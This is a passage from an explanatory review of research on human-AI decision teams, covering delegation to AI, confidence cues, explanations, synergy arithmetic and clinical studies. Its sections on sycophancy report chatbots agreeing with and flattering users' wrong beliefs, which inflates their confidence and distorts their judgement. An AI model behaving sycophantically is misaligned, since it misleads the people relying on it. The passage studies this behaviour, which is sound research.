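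The threshold is less of a worry, because the researchers set it using a separate group of people and did not tune it on the answers they were scoring. An employer would have to measure its own staff to set one, but a rough measurement would do, since inversion stayed above 84% for every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81. Researchers have also trained systems to decide when to defer to a person, which avoids setting a threshold by hand.

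However, the experiment may have overstated how much people contributed, because they chose from a list of ten answers, while the AI appears to have chosen from all 1,000 categories it knew. According to the 2019 version, the correct category was among the AI's top five for 94% of the photographs. With the same list of ten, the AI might have scored well above 77%, unless the nine wrong options were ones it tended to confuse with the correct one.

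Inversion also requires an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy. This classifier's average score was 0.769, and it got 77 of the 100 photographs right. But good calibration isn't enough, because an equally accurate AI that gave every photograph a score of 0.77 would also be well calibrated. The scores also have to be lower for the photographs the AI gets wrong.

Fügener and colleagues tested whether this would hold on harder material than the AI had trained on. They reduced the resolution of the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People alone scored 48.1%. Inversion reached about 63% at its best threshold, 0.50, and beat both the AI and the people at every threshold below 0.95. The researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results, but their original rule would have chosen almost the same one. The classifier's confidence was therefore still useful for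 identifying its errors, even when it was wrong nearly half the time. However, one kind of blurring is a mild test, and it doesn't show whether inversion would work on photographs of things the AI has never seen.

Finally, people have to be better than the AI on the cases they receive. The gain from inversion is

gain = share handed over × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

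If an AI hands over 30% of its cases, overall accuracy rises by ten percentage points only if people are about 33 points more accurate on those cases than the AI would have been. If people find the same cases hard, the gain shrinks or turns into a loss. Xu and colleagues chose questions because GPT-5-mini was unsure of them, and people working alone got 28% of them right, compared with 38% for the model. Inversion would therefore have lowered accuracy on those questions.

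Whatever its effect on accuracy, inversion reduces people's control over decisions. The AI decides which cases people see, so nobody gets the chance to catch a mistake it makes confidently. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge this loss of control. It would matter more in a court or a hospital than in a photo archive, and inversion may not be an option where the law requires a person to oversee each decision.

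### Telling people about the task and the AI

The workers with the delegate button knew the AI's overall accuracy but not which photographs it was good at. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether more information would help people decide which cases to hand over. They asked 240 people to judge whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours.

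One group of participants could look up facts about the task, such as how many people in a given occupation earn that much. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for people with a given characteristic. A third had both kinds of information, and a fourth had neither. Participants first decided which of the 12 cases to delegate, then answered all of them anyway, so the researchers knew what each person would have said about the delegated cases.

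| Information | Change in team accuracy | Change in cases delegated (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| About the task | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| About the AI | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

The changes are relative to the group with no information. Only the gain of 7.2 points is statistically significant (p = 0.003).

Delegating more cases can't fully explain the 7.2-point gain in the group with both kinds of information. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so delegating more could have helped, but this group delegated only 0.68 more cases out of 12, or 5.7%. Even if the AI had got all of those right and the participants would have got them all wrong, the gain would have been 5.7 points. The group must have chosen better which cases to delegate, or answered the ones it kept more accurately, and Spitzer and colleagues think it did both.

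People who learned only about the task kept more cases, and people who learned only about the AI handed more over, but neither group became reliably more accurate. This fits the example of the person who is 60% sure of her answer. She has to compare her own chance of being right with the AI's, so she needs to know about both.

It is less clear whether the information improved metaknowledge. In the group given both kinds of information, people's ratings of their own suitability for each case barely changed, while their ratings of the AI's suitability rose. They may have learned more about the AI than about themselves.

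### Muting a teammate

The people studied so far were amateurs at their tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI players. The 16 AI players ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were no longer new by 2026.

In one part of each game, a moderator read out a question whose clues got gradually easier, and any player could buzz in at any time. If a player answered wrongly before the end of the question, the team lost five points and could not answer that question again. The AI players buzzed in on their own, but a team could mute one for the rest of the game. Leaving an AI unmuted is a kind of delegation, because the team lets it answer without checking the answer first.

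Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI players on. Those eight captured 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. Their timing was poor, though. Only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already cost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. (The paper also says that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which cannot be right if these figures are.)

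The 79% is an estimate, because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if a muted AI had buzzed first, or the other way round. Still, it is much better than the result for the photograph workers, who would have done better by delegating everything.

One likely reason is that muting mostly requires knowledge of the AI. The best predictor of whether a team muted an AI was the AI's recent accuracy, which everybody at the table could hear. The human players didn't have to work out which of their own answers were wrong, though they seem to have been good at that too. Buzzing requires a player to judge whether she knows the answer yet, and only 20.0% of the human players' buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of the AI players' buzzes.

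One AI player buzzed after a first clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Inversion with a threshold of 0.717 would have kept the AI's answer.

In another part of the game, teams took advice from AI instead of delegating to it. They gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AI players, and then settled on a final one. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final ones, which is higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the right AI whenever at least one of the two had the answer. Over the tournament, teams got better at telling which AI to believe when the two disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later.

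So people can learn something about an AI from feedback, even if the photograph workers learned nothing about themselves from it. The results may not carry over to ordinary work, because the question writers looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, and because trivia players can often recognise a correct answer once they see it.

### Judging one's own work with a chatbot

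Metaknowledge is harder to define when a person works with a chatbot, because the answer she judges is partly the chatbot's. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic questions from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT-4o and then estimate how well they had done.

In the first experiment, people with AI scored about three points higher on 20 questions than people without it, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points (Renstrom, 2026). Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, so carelessness is not a good explanation. With the chatbot, weak and strong performers overestimated themselves about equally, so the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared.

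Someone who thinks she got 17 questions right when she got 13 will hand over too few and check too little. But she might be overconfident about every answer by the same amount and still be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, which is the metaknowledge that delegation requires. A simple instruction, such as handing over the one-third of questions she feels least sure about, would then work well. If she is as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, no instruction based on certainty can help her.

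*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, some of whom had worked with an AI assistant. It measured how often a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.75 for people without AI and 0.70 for people with an ordinary AI assistant. Both are clearly better than guessing, and the differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.66). But the measure leaves out anyone whose answers were all right or all wrong, almost half the people in the two groups above, so the study could have missed a modest effect of AI.

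People in that study also underestimated their scores on a final six-question test, by 0.93 without AI and 0.53 with it. The overestimation that Fernandes and colleagues found therefore does not always occur when people use AI. It may depend on the task, or on whether people are judging what they did with the chatbot or what they learned from it.

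## How the AI's confidence, explanations and agreement change trust

People who can't check an AI's answer directly rely on signs such as how sure the AI sounds, what reasons it gives and whether it agrees with them. Such a sign is useful if it leads people to accept right advice more readily than wrong advice. But it can raise accuracy even if it doesn't. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and a new screen design makes people accept 10 percentage points more of its advice, whether right or wrong. In 100 questions they gain 7.5 right answers and lose 2.5, so their score rises by five points without their getting better at spotting mistakes. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same design would lower their score by two points.

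### How sure the AI sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it could write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how confident the model is in an answer. Users normally see only the text, which can sound equally sure whether the model's confidence is 50% or 95%.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this confidence readers perceive. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Few participants knew the subjects well, so they mostly had to judge by the explanations. For the models tested, which are now old, the table shows how often a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

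| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did only slightly better than chance.

People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers included far more low-confidence questions than a normal set contains, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone with a realistic idea of a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

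In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied this wording independently of the model's real confidence, and also the length of the explanation. People believed answers more when the wording was surer or the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer).

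Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody used an AI whose wording consistently matched its confidence, but it suggests that such wording would help people judge the AI.

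However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants more accurate when they gave their own answers to the exam questions after seeing the model's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better one or can find one. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

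### Reasons for the answer

Before 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better in these studies than the person and the AI together. In one, people judging whether reviews were fake scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that scored 87% by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will look like an improvement.

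They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Each person decided whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. After each question, everyone learned whether they had been right.

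On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the words that most influenced the AI's answer were also highlighted. On all three tasks, all the pairs did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never improved scores significantly over showing just the AI's answer and confidence score.

The AI was right more often when its confidence score was high. It made one mistake on the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. A participant who copied the AI on the first 25 and ignored it on the rest, getting her usual 82% right there, would have scored 89%, the same as the real participants. She would have scored lower if the second 25 were also harder for people, which is possible. Some participants reported using a cutoff, often between 80% and 100% confidence. No group saw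 the AI's answers without the scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the scores.

Explanations did not raise overall accuracy because their effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

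They also tried giving the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. This made people agree with the AI less on those questions, as intended, but didn't make them significantly more accurate. As with the exam questions, people had a reason to doubt the answer but still needed to find the right one. On the beer reviews, people who saw explanations written by a person were no more accurate than people who saw only confidence scores, though more of them said the AI's assistance helped (70% compared with 57%).

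### When the AI's own assessments conflict

Some AI systems combine different types of data, such as photographs and written records, into one recommendation. Showing people what each type of data suggests could warn them when the two conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

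The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about each car three times, once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications and once with both. All participants saw the overall verdict, which was based on both. Half also saw the two separate verdicts. Written explanations were shown to half of the people who saw the separate verdicts and half of those who didn't. The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars, both when the two separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

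| Separate verdicts | Right advice followed, verdicts hidden | Right advice followed, verdicts shown | Wrong advice rejected, verdicts hidden | Wrong advice rejected, verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible disagreement did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Visible agreement made them accept more of both. Their accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

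The AI was just as accurate when its verdicts conflicted as when they agreed, so people were wrong to find agreement reassuring. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Ignoring disagreement was reasonable, and the experiment therefore can't show whether people would treat it as a warning if it did predict mistakes. People also got no feedback that could have taught them what disagreement meant. The size of the fall from 37.5% to 25.0% is uncertain, because only eight of the cars had wrong advice and agreeing verdicts.

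The written explanations worked slightly better. People who saw them followed right advice more often (74.6% compared with 69.9%) and rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% compared with 40.0%), though the second difference could be chance. The effect on right advice did not differ significantly from the effect on wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues do not claim that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Even people who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations scored 66.9%, well below the AI's 75%.

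One possible reason, which Mishra and colleagues discuss, is that the explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. A buyer can check a claim that the photographs show a dent, but she can't judge whether the mileage justifies the price unless she already knows what such cars cost.

### When the AI agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already thinks. Most advisers in the experiments so far could not be sycophantic, because researchers had fixed their advice before the participant answered, but a chatbot often learns the user's opinion before it responds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average.

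If the AI in the invented example of 100 cases had adopted the person's answer every time, the pair would have scored 70, the same as the person alone, so the AI would have been useless. Yet the measures of Schemmer and colleagues would have shown no misplaced trust, because they leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's.

Sycophancy can also lead to both kinds of misplaced trust. If an AI endorses a user's wrong answer, she becomes surer of it and more likely to reject the right answer the next time someone offers it (under-reliance). She may also conclude that the AI is good at this kind of question, since it gave the answer she believes is right, which makes her more likely to follow it when it is wrong about something else (over-reliance).

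Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who doesn't realise that the AI is choosing evidence to suit her. In an invented example, a user is trying to work out a hidden rule for number sequences. She thinks it is equally likely to be a narrow rule that allows 10 sequences or a broad rule that allows 100, including those 10. She guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her one of the 10 sequences. If she assumes the chatbot picked it at random from the sequences the true rule allows, it was ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1/10 compared with 1/100), so her confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 91%.

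The chatbot would have shown her the same kind of sequence whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing. Another user who guesses the broad rule will mostly see sequences that rule out the narrow one, and will become sure of the broad one. If half of all users guess each rule, their average belief in the narrow rule stays at exactly 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, individual users become more certain but as a group get no closer to the truth.

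### Effects on attitudes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy in personal advice. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on every post said the poster had, but the models disagreed in 51% of cases on average. That figure alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a model answering at random would also side with the poster about half the time. But on a separate set of open-ended questions, the models also endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did.

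In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

In the live experiment, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses as better, trusted its competence 8% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Results for the imagined disputes followed the same pattern, with larger effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends.

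Agreement increased people's trust both in themselves and in the AI, as expected from the argument about the two errors. But the agreeable AI was compared only with an AI instructed to find fault, and there was no group without AI, so the difference between the groups could come partly from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody could check whether participants were in the right. Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions, and did not test whether people who trusted the agreeable AI more would later follow its wrong advice.

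### Effects on accuracy

Batista and Griffiths measured accuracy by asking 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with help from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two". Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, saw a new sequence from the chatbot, and revised their guess over three rounds.

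| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Be agreeable, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. The ordinary chatbot's tone probably wasn't the main problem, since people did no worse with the chatbot instructed to be agreeable. The choice of sequences seems to matter more. However, the difference between contradicting and confirming people's guesses could be due to chance (p = 0.143). The study also had no group without a chatbot, and random examples from the true rule are better evidence than most people can get in real life.

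*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without AI and reached a more encouraging result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market, dividing an investment or giving money to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

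The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leanings than against them. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings on average, so those who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

Moving away from a first leaning isn't an improvement in itself, because the leaning may have been right. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also raised accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no AI. People's confidence rose by a similar amount (0.14 standard deviations). Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave enough useful information to outweigh its bias towards the user's view.

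Sycophancy still made people move away from their leanings less, though those who used the more sycophantic chatbot did not end up significantly further apart than people without AI. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found instead that people preferred the agreeable AI, but the two studies made different comparisons. People may prefer an AI that takes their side to one that condemns them, without wanting more flattery than chatbots already give.

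The two experiments on accuracy also used the chatbot differently. In the number task, it supplied all the new evidence, so people had little else to go on when its choice of examples was biased. In the 30 decisions, people had a full description of the problem, and the chatbot could explain how to solve it or point out something they had missed. Sycophancy may therefore do the most harm when people depend on the AI for facts as well as opinions, though neither experiment tested this directly.

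## Why the pair can do worse than the AI alone

In the invented example of 100 cases, the AI scored 80 alone and the person scored 77 with its help. The person never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, so the pair's answers differed from the AI's only in the 13 cases where the person overruled it. The person was right in five of those cases and the AI in eight, which left the pair three points behind.

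The same subtraction works for any pair that sticks to shared answers:

pair's score − AI's score = right human answers kept − right AI answers rejected

On questions with two options, the pair beats the AI only if the person is right more than half the time when overruling it. Whether the pair beats the person alone depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree and the person gives way.

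### What changes with a better AI

Suppose a new AI scores 95, while the person would still score 70 alone.

| Who is right before they confer | AI that scores 80 | AI that scores 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 67 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 28 |
| Only the person | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 2 |

The person now has only three right answers to contribute, and 28 chances to reject a right answer from the AI. Even someone who keeps all three only ties with the AI if they reject three of the 28, and loses by 94 to 95 if they reject four. With the weaker AI, someone who kept all ten of their right answers could have rejected nine of the AI's 20 and still done better than the AI alone.

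To beat the weaker AI, the person must be more than twice as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right (20 divided by 10). To beat the stronger one, they must be more than nine times as likely (28 divided by 3). The person in the example overruled the AI in 50% of the disagreements where it was wrong and 40% of those where it was right, so they were only 1.25 times as likely to overrule it when it was wrong.

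If that person treats the new AI's advice in the same way, the pair will score about 85, which is eight points better than before but ten points below the AI alone. The gap used to be three points. An employer who compares the new pair with the old one will see the new AI as a success, but if the comparison is with the AI alone, the person will look like a liability.

### The conditions for synergy

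In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this reasoning into theorems. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. This gives eight possible patterns, and the conditions for synergy depend on how often the patterns occur relative to one another.

The first condition, Human Correction, holds if the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer against right advice. The second, Algorithmic Correction, holds if switching to the AI's answer fixes more mistakes than it causes. For pairs that never change an answer the person and the AI agree on, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

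Real people do sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. The general version of the first condition allows for this:

right human answers kept − right AI answers rejected > shared right answers abandoned − shared wrong answers corrected

The general version of the second condition has the same right-hand side.

The theorems mostly restate how the scores add up, so anyone who has the counts needed to check their conditions could also total the scores and see whether the pair beat the AI alone. The conditions can't predict how a new pair will do, but they can help identify what went wrong with a pair that has already been tested.

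Appropriate reliance does not guarantee synergy. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. A person who accepts 20 of the stronger AI's 28 right answers and keeps two of their own three meets both conditions, but the pair still scores 89, six points below the AI alone.

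### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven earlier studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
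| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 223 (91%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 83 (86%) | 102 of 173 (59%) |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 485 (85%) | 649 of 1,025 (63%) |
| Small bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 397 (85%) | 350 of 534 (66%) |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 635 (78%) | 345 of 519 (66%) |
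| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,494 (64%) | 251 of 1,078 (23%) |

(For the knee, heart and X-ray studies, the counts are higher than the stated numbers of clinicians and cases would produce. Campagner and colleagues do not explain why.)

The pair did worse than the AI alone in the first four studies, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. In the last three, the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI, and the pair did better than either alone. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, while Human Correction failed only in the first four.

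Campagner and colleagues argue that a strong AI can make people less and less willing to correct it, so that the pair loses the benefit of what the people know. They call this a "dominance trap".

Their own counts don't fit that explanation well. If the clinicians had stopped correcting the AI, they would have given up many of their own right answers. In the four failed studies, they kept 85% to 91% of them, a larger share than in two of the three successful ones. They did worse than the AI because they also rejected most of its right answers. In the knee study, the pair would have done better than the AI if the radiologists had accepted about 50 more of the 284 right answers they were offered.

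Synergy is harder to achieve when the AI is much better than the person, and the arithmetic above is enough to explain why. The colitis readers rejected about as much right advice as the readers in the bowel study, but the pair still beat both the readers alone and the AI alone because the readers had more right answers of their own to contribute. They weren't good at telling right advice from wrong. They were 1.5 times as likely to follow the AI when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with 1.7 to 2.8 times in the four failed studies.

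In the colitis study, the pair got 70 more decisions right than the clinicians alone, out of 4,336. More than half of that gain (a net 37 decisions) came from cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer had both been right or both been wrong. A second look at the same video might have produced those changes without any AI.

A strong AI might still make people less careful. To test that, researchers would have to vary only the AI's accuracy. Dell'Acqua did this with recruiters, who took less care when their AI was more accurate. The seven clinical studies differ in too many other ways to test it. For example, clinicians rejected about a fifth of the correct advice in the two studies with a real AI and more than half in the five with a simulated one, but those studies also covered different diseases and involved different doctors.

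### Why confidence isn't enough

A natural way to settle a disagreement is to go with whoever is more confident. This sounds safe if both parties are well calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it isn't. An invented example shows how it can go wrong:

| Cases | Person | AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% sure of yes | 80% sure of yes | Yes |
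| 15 | 80% sure of yes | 60% sure of no | No |
| 15 | 60% sure of no | 80% sure of yes | No |
| 10 | 60% sure of no | 60% sure of no | Yes |

The person and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The person is 80% sure of "yes" in 75 cases and is right in 60 of them (80%). They are 60% sure of "no" in the other 25 and are right in 15 (60%). The same is true of the AI, so each gets 75 of the 100 cases right alone.

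In the 30 cases where the person and the AI disagree, the more confident one is always wrong. A pair that follows the more confident one therefore scores only 60, well below what either would score alone. Averaging their two probabilities gives the same result, because the average favours the more confident one's answer. For example, if one gives an 80% chance of "yes" and the other gives 40%, the average is 60%, so the pair answers "yes".

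The example works because calibration is measured across all the cases in which somebody is 80% sure. They can be right in 80% of those cases and still never be right in the ones where the other party disagrees, as happens here.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the less accurate party in some situations. The only exception is that the rule can safely follow a calibrated party that is 100% sure, because that party is then always right, which is not guaranteed at 95%.

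Peng and colleagues see a possible division of labour in this exception, where one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to fix obvious mistakes. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case.

The theorem is about guarantees, and a rule that fails in some contrived situation may work well in most real ones. Peng and colleagues also identify two ways to do better. First, combining the parties' answers can work if they make their mistakes independently, which is why a majority vote often beats a single voter. Second, the pair can use a record of how both parties answered past cases and who was right. Such a record for the 100 cases above would show that the pair should follow the *less* confident party, which would score 90.

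The theorem also doesn't apply to a person who looks at the case itself, since it covers only rules that use nothing but the probabilities. Campagner and colleagues describe the result as covering rules that use each party's overall accuracy. This understates the result, because the rules it covers can use each party's confidence in each case.

### What calibration survives

Some systems use software to combine the person's answer with the AI's, rather than letting either one settle disagreements. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects each party's calibration. They assume that the AI reports a probability for every possible answer, while the person gives only an answer. A doctor who says "cancer" might be 55% or 95% sure, but the software receives the same word either way. They prove that the methods they studied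 can preserve the AI's calibration but not the person's.

Delegation avoids this problem because each party's answer stays as it was, but choosing who answers is difficult too. The part of the system that chooses must distinguish cases where the person is better from cases where the AI is. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the more expert the person is, the finer these distinctions have to be. If the person relies on information that the system can't observe, it can't make the ideal choice. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know when her own judgement is better than the AI's, but software that has only the scan can't determine this.

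This limits how good delegation can get but doesn't make it useless. In the photograph experiment, inversion with one crude threshold still beat the AI alone by ten points. But animal photographs suit such a rule because people have no private information about them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

It is hard for a person and an AI to form independent judgements when they look at the same material. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own reading, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. They would therefore count a shadow twice if the AI had noticed it too.

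*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. The person and the AI each hold a number of clues about a yes-or-no question. "Capability" is how informative a party's clues are altogether, and "overlap" is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. "Trust" is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, compared with the weight a rational person who saw the overlap the same way would give it. The word here describes behaviour, not an attitude.

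Someone with capability *c* who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(*c*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with capability 1 is therefore right 76.0% of the time, and an AI with capability 0.5 is right 69.1% of the time. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, the pair's accuracy is

Φ( (H + tA) / √(2(H + t²A + 2tAλ)) )

where H is the person's capability, A the AI's, t is trust and λ is overlap. The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting, and it disappears if there is no overlap.

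Now suppose the overlap is 0.8, as it would be if the person had ten equally useful clues and the AI had five, four of which the person also had. The AI adds only one new clue. At trust 1, the formula gives 1.5 / √4.6, or about 0.70, so the pair is right 75.8% of the time, slightly less often than the person would be alone. With no overlap, the same AI would have raised the person's accuracy to 80.7%.

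The table below gives results at three levels of trust. The second column is for this AI, and the third is for a much stronger one, with capability 3 and an overlap of only 0.1.

| | Weak AI, mostly shared evidence | Strong AI, mostly new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| AI alone | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| Pair, trust 0.3 | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| Pair, trust 1 | 75.8% | 90.6% |
| Pair, trust 2 | 74.5% | 90.5% |

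Some distrust protects the person when the AI is weak. At trust 0.3 she is no better at noticing the overlap, but she gives the repeated evidence so little weight that it does no harm. Her score of 76.3% is the best any weighting could achieve here, because she sees only the AI's overall opinion and can't pick out its one new clue.

The same distrust hurts the pair's performance when the AI is strong. At trust 0.3 the pair scores 2.2 points less than the AI alone, while at trust 1 it scores higher than either member alone. So there is no single right level of trust in this model, and advice to "trust AI more" or "trust AI less" could be wrong for one of two systems that the same person uses.

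When a person has trust 1 and ignores an overlap of 0.8, the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is between about 71% and 78%. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. Kong and colleagues prove that the range shrinks as the overlap grows and disappears when the AI has no evidence of its own.

In this model, a fully rational person working with an AI would never do worse than the person or the AI alone, because she would know how much of their evidence was shared and weight it accordingly. But ignoring the overlap with a weak AI's evidence does little damage in these examples, only 0.2 points with trust 1 and 1.5 points with trust 2. Double counting can make a pair do worse than the person alone, but it would not be enough to explain large losses.

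### How much weight people gave a chatbot

Kong and colleagues then estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used 2,199 answers from 315 of the workers, who answered alone, consulted either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b (both now old models), and answered again.

| | AI alone | Pair |
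|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Help from the AI raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4% across both models. But people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone (p = 0.002). People with Llama did slightly better than Llama alone, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55).

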